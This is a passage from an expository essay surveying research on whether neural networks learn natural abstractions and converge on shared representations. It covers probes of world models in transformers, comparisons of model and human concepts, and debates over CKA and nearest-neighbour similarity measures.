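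To check whether the model used the patterns, the researchers picked pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. When the taxi reached one, they replaced its pattern with the other's. In 200 trials, the model made the right move for the other intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection's pattern and never when they changed nothing. They also found a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, which they call a compass. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but was much worse at reaching distant places.

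The model has a good map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so many of their patterns overlap, and a weak signal for the right intersection can activate a wrong one. This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training, when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 0.1% of ordinary trips but 5.4% of the trips used to draw the map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate with difficult detours rose from 63% to 72%. Position errors therefore account for part of the problem, though many trips still failed after this change.

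The overlap is also less harmful than it might be because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so the model can often confuse two of them and still make a legal move. Early in training, the model groups intersections by their legal moves, and it learns to tell the members of each group apart only later.

The models trained on shortest routes still did poorly. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections inside them, although both models represented direction to some extent. All three models were trained on routes through the same city, but shortest routes mostly repeat the same choices, while random routes approach each intersection from many directions. Text about the world is likely to be repetitive in the same way, because people write about what they usually do.

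What a model has to predict also affects what it learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reported a compression score of 0.71 on random routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller models and found a much smaller improvement in that score, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the share of streets that a probe could recover rose from 82% to 95%.

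### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of planets at regular intervals, it predicted their next positions almost perfectly. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, and could then apply the same law to other problems.

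To see which of the two the model resembled, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the forces acting on the planets. It predicted the forces at other points on the orbits poorly. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems, and got a different formula for each sample. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they used the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law for all five samples.

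One obvious objection to this test is that a model can't work out a planet's mass, or the full force on it, from positions alone, because the mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by providing two true forces for each test orbit, so that only the distance from the sun changed between the known and unknown cases. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the model still failed.

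The force experiment is part of a broader test that doesn't depend on probes. Researchers create many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, train the model briefly on each, and see how it generalises. If the model organises its knowledge by state, it should treat two histories alike if they lead to the same state. The transformer did badly on Othello. Mamba, a network of another design, often reconstructed a board with some wrong discs but exactly the right legal moves, so it seems to have learned just enough of the board to predict the next move.

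In the same experiments, Vafa and colleagues also trained the Othello transformer to predict which player had more discs. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical network that hadn't first been trained to predict moves. It had therefore learned a good deal about the board from predicting moves, even though it didn't use the board consistently when it had only a hundred examples of a new task.

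A small version of the force test covered three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the models weren't told that the numbers were forces. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so the test shows that they failed to recognise where it applied, not that they lacked the concept.

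In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the 2025 model had failed. One problem was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network began with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe of the tokens recovered only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the model learned to recover from small errors.

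They then varied how much of the past the model could see. With 100 positions available, a probe recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly, and recovered the force less well. With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the probe explained 99.9% of the variation in the force. Two positions are enough because the next one is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²,

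where r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations, and a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration to do any better than that, while a model with a long history can fit a curve and continue it.

The ellipse is a valid abstraction on Wentworth's theory, although Liu and colleagues treat it as a lesser achievement than the force. An orbit's shape stays the same over time, and an astronomer can work it out from any reasonable stretch of the path, so the early and late positions both carry information about it. The force changes from moment to moment, but different orbits share the law that connects it to distance. A model trained on orbits around one kind of sun gains little from representing that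 law as a separate quantity. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse.

These results depend on linear probes, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using them requires knowing what to look for. They also didn't edit the represented force to test whether the network used it. But the experiment shows that the same orbits can produce two different summaries, depending on a design choice. Newton's version appeared only when the engineers built in the assumption that the next moment depends on the immediate past. This assumption is a form of locality, which a learner also needed in order to prefer "green" to "grue".

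### Comparing models' concepts with people's

Researchers can check what a model has learned about streets and orbits against correct answers, but for most everyday concepts the best available standard is what people think. *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Du et al., 2025) tested models with an odd-one-out task. The model saw three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a hammer, and chose the one least like the others. From 4.7 million model choices covering 1,854 objects, Du's team calculated 66 dimensions that best explained the choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a kind of food, and the objects clustered in much the same way as they do in human judgements.

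The match is weaker for what people learn through their bodies. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is, and others covered how strongly people experience it through smell, touch, or moving a particular body part. Models agreed with people most on the general qualities, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on the ratings related to vision. Someone who has only read about roses can learn that they are pleasant and that people give them to each other, but may have little idea how strongly they smell compared with lilac.

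In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models sort things into categories as people do. They used psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people rated how typical items were of a category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' word vectors formed clusters that matched the human categories well above chance, but they matched the typicality ratings much less closely. The clusters also scored higher than the human categories on a measure of efficiency that rewards having few groups and small differences within each group.

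That could be a problem for human-compatibility, since it might mean that human categories aren't the best summaries. But the study measured the differences between items using the models' own vectors, which favors clusters found among those vectors. People also use their categories for purposes the measure doesn't cover, such as inferring which animals can fly.

Some theories of language learning say that children begin with particular words and generalise later, while others say that they use abstract categories from early on. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied how categories form by tracking the predictions of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, during training. When the model learned a construction, it treated words of the same class alike before it distinguished between them. For example, a model might first learn that some food comes after "she ate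 the", and only later that "toast" is more likely at breakfast than "soup". Different kinds of behaviour appeared abruptly, one after another. The Manhattan model similarly grouped intersections by their legal moves before it could tell them apart, so coarse categories may be the easiest way for a predictor to start improving. These results don't show whether children learn in the same order.

### Concepts that are already in the text

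All of these comparisons have the same limitation as evidence for the hypothesis, because a model that predicts English has to learn the categories of English whether or not they are natural. The agreement that Du's team found shows that text is enough to transmit human concepts, but not that the model would have learned them from the world without text. The limitation applies even more to Jian and Manning's categories, because some of them are categories of language itself.

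Disagreements between models and people are more informative. If smell left clear enough traces in everything people write, a good predictor could recover it, as Herschel detected infrared from its heat. The gap in Xu's results suggests that these models hadn't done so, and that their concepts matched people's best where people write the most. The gap may not be permanent, since the largest models in the colour studies worked out typical colours that writers seldom mention.

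The models of streets and board games give better evidence that prediction can produce a concept nobody supplied. The Othello data contained no description of a board, and the Manhattan routes didn't name the intersections between the start and the destination. Both networks nevertheless formed summaries that a person would recognise, and edits showed that the networks used these summaries. The evidence is limited because people invented the game, laid out the streets and chose how to write down the moves. Unlike a forest, the game and the streets also follow exact rules.

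Of the things summarised in these cases, only the orbits aren't a human creation. The networks in that case represented either an ellipse or a force, both of which physicists use. But researchers tested for quantities physicists already had names for, so they couldn't have found a summary no person has ever used.

A stricter test would be to remove a concept from the text before training. Researchers could delete every passage that mentions temperature or uses words such as "hot" and "degrees", then train a model on the rest. Sentences about melting snow, sweating runners and burnt toast would remain. If the model developed a single internal quantity that linked them, and editing that quantity changed the model's predictions about all three, this would be much better evidence that temperature is a natural summary of what the sentences describe. A sceptic could still reply that the people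 who wrote those sentences had the concept and chose what to mention with it in mind.

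## Whether independently trained models converge, and on what

If "tree" is a natural abstraction, a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text should both learn it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Minyoung Huh and colleagues, 2024), which began the present debate, makes the closely related prediction that neural networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from enough of them come to represent the things that cast them.

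### Projections of one world

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of events. They treat images and sentences as projections of the same events, since a camera can record an event as an image and a writer can describe it in a sentence. They expect larger networks to represent these events in more similar ways, for three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. Wentworth's argument from limited capacity partly conflicts with this prediction, because a network large enough to track every detail would have less need to summarise.

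The mathematical argument assumes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. Neither kind of observation loses any information. A learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it succeeds, the vectors f(a) and f(b) that it assigns to two observations satisfy

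f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c.

The product on the left measures how similar the vectors are. P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, P(a) and P(b) are their overall frequencies, and c is a constant. Suppose rain and umbrellas each make up 10% of events. If they were unrelated, 1% of nearby pairs would consist of rain and an umbrella, in that order. If the true figure is 5%, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. Each event has one image and one word, so these frequencies are the same for images as for words. A vision learner and a language learner therefore end up with the same similarity for every pair of events, apart from the constant.

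Real observations do lose information. If a writer calls red and blue umbrellas simply "umbrellas", two events have the same description and the proof no longer applies. Some ideas, such as a belief in free speech, are also hard to show in a photograph. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases two models can agree only up to a limit set by the information their data share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and found longer captions matched the pictures better.

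The proof also requires the same events to occur equally often in both learners' data. Human-produced data break this condition, since writers are far more likely to mention that a banana is green than that it is yellow. A learner that matched such data perfectly would converge on what people write about or photograph, depending on whether it was trained on text or photographs.

As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear close together in small photographs, and separately by language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colour differences. The language models' match is striking because they had only read about colour, but both the cameras and the colour words were designed around human vision.

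### Comparing four pictures

Two networks' vectors usually differ in length, and their individual numbers have no common meaning. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the same inputs. For example, three models might each place pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry at the corners of a rectangle, with the animals at one end and the vehicles at the other.

| Model | Distance from cat to dog | Distance from cat to car |
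|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 100 |
| C | 11 | 10 |

One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, lists the k inputs closest to each input in each of two models and calculates the share that the two lists have in common. Suppose k is 1. In models A and B, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog and the car's is the lorry, so A and B score 100%. In model C, the cat's nearest neighbour is the car, so A and C score zero for the cat.

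The other common measure, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the whole layout. It takes each picture's position relative to the centre of the rectangle and multiplies the positions together to give a similarity for every pair. In model A, the cat's similarities to itself, the dog, the car and the lorry are 55.25, 5.25, −5.25 and −55.25. In model C they are 55.25, −5.25, 5.25 and −55.25. CKA multiplies the matching entries of the two models' tables, adds up the results and divides by the overall size of the tables, so that identical layouts score 1. For A and C this gives

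(55.25² − 5.25²) / (55.25² + 5.25²) ≈ 0.98.

| Models | Nearest neighbours in common | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0.78 |
| A and C | 0% | 0.98 |
| B and C | 0% | 0.64 |

The two measures rank the pairs differently because a small change in distance can swap nearest neighbours, while CKA mostly responds to the largest distances.

### The experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by how far they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs. They grouped the models by how many of 19 test tasks each could do well, and found that models in the more capable groups agreed more with one another. This is consistent with convergence on the world, but the most capable models may also have been the most alike in design and training data. Seventeen of the models were transformers and the other 61 were ResNets, an older convolutional design. Many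 of the ResNets had learned from synthetic pictures.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models' lists of ten neighbours shared an average of 1.6 items. Unrelated lists would share about 0.1, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

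CLIP, a vision model trained to match pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. The agreement fell when engineers trained it further to classify pictures, so some of the similarity comes from shared data. Vision models trained without labels or captions are better evidence that the similarity comes from the world, although people still chose what to photograph and wrote the captions used in the test.

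### Correcting for chance

Huh and colleagues chose a nearest-neighbour measure after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind. They thought CKA was too strict because it also counts how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined both measures and identified two ways larger models can appear more alike by chance.

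CKA depends partly on how many numbers each vector contains. If two models each gave 1,024 inputs random vectors of 1,024 numbers, their CKA would be about 0.5. With 8,192 numbers per vector, it would be about 0.9. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so in both models each input is similar only to itself, which makes the two tables of similarities nearly the same. By contrast, the chance score for nearest neighbours depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs.

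The number of layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to rise with the number of comparisons even if the models are no more alike. In the same way, the highest of ten fair dice averages 5.8, while a single die averages 3.5. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model produces 768 scores, of which only the highest is reported.

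To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the highest score each time. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and perfect similarity stayed at 1. For example, if the real score were 0.60 and the threshold 0.50, the corrected score would be (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20.

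They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that considers only very short distances showed no agreement after the correction, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with video models, provided the video models were large enough.

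Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. Their correction makes coincidence an unlikely explanation for the agreement between vision and language models. But shuffling breaks every link between a picture and its caption, including links that exist only because a person wrote the caption to describe the picture. As a result, the corrected score can't separate the influence of the world from the influence of the people who recorded it.

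### What remains in dispute

The claim that global convergence disappears may depend on the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the threshold is the highest shuffled score across all layers, which may come from a different layer than the one where the models really agree. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with the right captions and 0.20 with shuffled ones, while another pair scores 0.45 either way. Correcting the highest score gives (0.50 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.09. Correcting the first pair by its own shuffled score gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.375. If large models are more likely to have a layer with a high chance score, the correction can hide growing agreement in other layers.

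For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of each model taken alone, which suggests that the correction caused it, rather than a loss of agreement. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

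Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues report that *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbour agreement collapses in larger collections unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. A dog's ten nearest neighbours among a thousand photographs may be any ten dogs, but among a million they may all be the same breed in the same pose. Two models that both group dogs together can still disagree about which poses are similar. Shi and colleagues think this shift to finer comparisons explains at least part of the collapse. In their tests, agreement stayed nearly stable when each list of neighbours covered a fixed fraction of the collection. Under either interpretation, the evidence for convergence is stronger for broad categories than for fine distinctions.

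In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agreement is only local. They argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because their local measure compared which inputs are close while their global measure compared overall distances. You and colleagues therefore added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. Models' trees also overlapped more as capability grew, even after correction. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened, for both trees and neighbours.

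In models A and B, the tree links cat to dog and car to lorry, then joins one animal to one vehicle, so two of its three links are between nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where about 88% of the links that the trees shared were between nearest neighbours. The trees also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but the study did not establish that this excess changed with model size. The overlap of whole trees therefore overstates the evidence for shared large-scale structure.

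### Networks that have learned nothing

Shared architecture can make models similar before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while models with the same architectures but random, untrained weights averaged 0.864. Agreement on nearest neighbours was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

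The CKA figures need some caution, because random vectors of 3,000 numbers would also score about 0.8 on 800 inputs. When Usama and Chang split the problems by difficulty, the trained models scored between 0.83 and 0.90, but the smaller groups, with about 200 problems each, may have raised the scores. The neighbour figures are harder to dismiss, since chance would give less than 0.01. Untrained networks probably match because texts that share words produce similar activity even in a network with random settings. Training could replace this similarity based on wording with a smaller similarity based on meaning. The drop therefore makes a high score between two language models weak evidence that they share concepts, but it doesn't prove that the trained models share none.

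Usama and Chang also found that agreement between models depends on the stage of processing. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models also agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, at 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. The Platonic hypothesis predicts more agreement on problems that models get right, but this appeared in only one of the four subjects.

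Studies of the brain have run into the same problem with untrained networks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activity, and several found that larger models give better predictions. But when one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Other studies found that particular linguistic properties have effects that the length of the vectors doesn't explain. Brains and transformers have very different designs, so any agreement that remains after these controls is useful evidence, though it could still come from language, which both have learned from people.

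### Attributes and frequent words

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why objects might have the same neighbours in different models but not the same distances between them. They treat an object's representation as a sum of vectors, one for each of its attributes, plus noise. The attributes should be the same for every model because they are facts about the object, but the direction and strength of each attribute's vector depend on the model. A cat and a dog are both furry, living and four-legged, so they are close together in any model that represents those attributes well. How much closer they are than a cat and a car depends on how strongly each model weights "furry".

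Features extracted from the models with sparse autoencoders often agreed across models better than the full vectors did. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling all vectors to the same length also increased agreement, as one would expect if training or design adds a bias that accounts for some of the difference between models.

Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and other text models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement seems to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as errors usually do when a sample grows. If so, a word that is four times as common would have about half the error. This helps explain why better models agree more, since they usually learn from more or cleaner data. It also means that convergence depends on what people write about. Two models may agree much more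 closely on "money" than on some rare mineral because people write more about money, even if the mineral is the more natural kind of thing.

### The same environment through different encoders

World models, which predict how a scene will change after an action, allow a more controlled comparison. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained predictors in five simulated environments, including a maze, a block-pushing task and a length of rope. Every predictor had the same transformer design and training goal. They differed in the encoder, a separate vision network that turned each picture into numbers and stayed fixed while the predictor trained. Of the four kinds of encoder, three were transformers and one was a ResNet.

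During training, most of the predictors with transformer encoders became more similar to a reference predictor, judged by nearest neighbours. Learning to predict the environment seems to have created some agreement beyond what the encoders already shared. Li and colleagues found that agreement between predictors was usually lower after one round of training than agreement between the raw encoders, then often rose again by the tenth round. The predictors did not in general become more like their own encoders over the same period. In several cases, the team could also connect part of one predictor to part of another with a small adapter and lose little of the system's ability to plan.

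The predictor with the ResNet encoder never moved clearly towards the others. This fits the Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis, which predicts agreement mainly among similar learners. But the ResNet system also succeeded at the block-pushing task only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference system, so it may not have learned the environment well enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. All the predictors also had the same design and goal, so their agreement might not extend to systems that differ in either.

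### Translation without pairs

If two models arrange things the same way, we should be able to translate between them without being told which vectors correspond. Suppose two models each represent our four pictures, with the animals 10 apart, the vehicles 4 apart and a wide gap between the two groups. Someone with only unlabelled points from each model could match the close pair in one with the close pair in the other, and so identify the vehicles. This would fail with the rectangle of model A, because swapping the animals with the vehicles leaves every distance unchanged.

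Huh and colleagues noted that convergence would make such translation easier, and suggested that it might explain earlier successes in translating between languages and between kinds of picture without matched examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a method for translating text embeddings, the vectors that models use to represent whole passages. They used unmatched vectors from two models to train a translator whose output had to be hard to tell apart from the second model's own vectors and had to translate back into the originals. The translated vectors were often close to those the second model would have given the same passages.

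This suggests that some text models share more than local neighbourhoods, because a translator without matched examples has to rely on the shape of the whole collection. It doesn't contradict the finding of Gröger and colleagues, who compared language models with vision models rather than with other language models. Text models learn from overlapping kinds of writing and mostly have similar designs, so a shared shape is easy to explain without appealing to the structure of the world.

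### Controls that would separate the explanations

Two models can agree because they learned about the same world, trained on the same data, or were built in similar ways. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor at a time. Some of the evidence comes from stitching, in which the early layers of one network feed into the later layers of another through a simple transformation. If the combined network still works well, the two networks represent their inputs in compatible ways. Huh and colleagues describe experiments from 2015 that stitched together vision networks trained on different collections of photographs, and later experiments that stitched networks trained with labels to networks trained without them.

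| Control | Explanation it tests | Existing evidence | What the systems still had in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data | The same examples | Networks trained on photographs of objects and of places can work together | Human photographers and similar designs |
| Different sensors | The quirks of one instrument | Vision and language models share more neighbours than chance allows | People took the pictures and wrote the captions |
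| Different objectives | A common training goal | Networks trained with and without labels can work together | The same kind of pictures |
| Different designs | Similar architecture | Language models help to predict brain activity | Human language |
| No training | Architecture and the wording of the inputs | Untrained language models agree more than trained ones | Design and test problems |

Overlap in training data appears to matter a good deal. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Zeyu Li and colleagues as evidence that models are similar partly because their datasets and tasks overlap. The structure of the world may also contribute, but experiments have to remove the overlap before they can measure that contribution.

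A stronger experiment would vary all four factors together. Two datasets, two kinds of sensor, two objectives and two designs would give 16 kinds of model. Researchers could then compare how much models agree when they differ in one factor with how much they agree when they differ in all four. Unlabelled readings from optical and radio telescopes would suit this experiment. If models that differed in all four factors still agreed more than untrained models and shuffled pairs did, a common world would be the best remaining explanation.

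Researchers could also train two networks with the same design and training method in simulated environments that differ only in their physical laws, then test both on the same pictures. Any agreement between them must come from the design, the training method or the pictures, so it serves as a baseline. Two networks trained in the same environment should agree more than this baseline if they have learned its structure.

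### From similar geometry to a shared natural latent

Even agreement that passed every control would not be the kind that the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts. A natural latent is defined by the information it carries about separate parts of the world, and similarity scores don't measure that. In the four-picture example, models A, B and C differ only in how much they stretch the rectangle in each direction, so anyone who knows the stretch can convert one into another exactly. All three therefore contain the same information about which picture the model was given, although their CKA scores go as low as 0.64. A model D that copied B but put the cat and the dog at one point and the car and the lorry at another would have a CKA of 0.99995 with B, despite having lost the information that separates the two pictures in each pair.

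*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that any claim about representations must specify which changes count as mere changes of description. A, B and C are the same representation if stretching counts, but they are different if only rotation and uniform resizing count. The translation theorem for natural latents is more permissive than either standard because it allows any reversible relabelling. This is arguably too permissive, since an encrypted copy of a concept would count as the same concept.

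Philosophers have raised a different objection. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, borrow an example from Jerry Fodor, who asked what a mental state represents if dogs normally cause it but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. It might represent dogs, or things that are either dogs or dimly lit horses. Two networks that confuse the same horses with dogs will have similar geometry on either reading. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on how later parts of the system use the state. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that representations align but considers the Platonic explanation unmotivated, partly because a "statistical model of reality" may not be the kind of thing to which representations could converge.

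Researchers can test whether a network uses what it represents. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 63% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared a little information about correctness. But they hardly seemed to use it, since removing the activity that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the test.

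A direct test for natural latents would check a feature from one network for redundancy and mediation, for example across the left and right halves of many photographs of bicycles. The colour of the frame is redundant but would not mediate, because the halves also share the lighting, the background and the size of the bicycle. The candidate would have to include these as well. If it met both conditions, the last step would be to look for it in a second, independently trained network, where the translation theorem guarantees it will be found if the theorem's premises hold. The networks could pass this test even if the same images had completely different nearest neighbours in each.

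Mediation is the harder condition to check, because researchers who find no remaining dependence may have used a predictor too weak to detect it. Wentworth's early search for local abstractions in an image-generating network, still unpublished in 2023, took a roughly similar approach. Kirchner's condensation scores for small language models measure a related property and could be extended to pairs of networks. It would be easiest to start with a simulated world whose natural latents are known.
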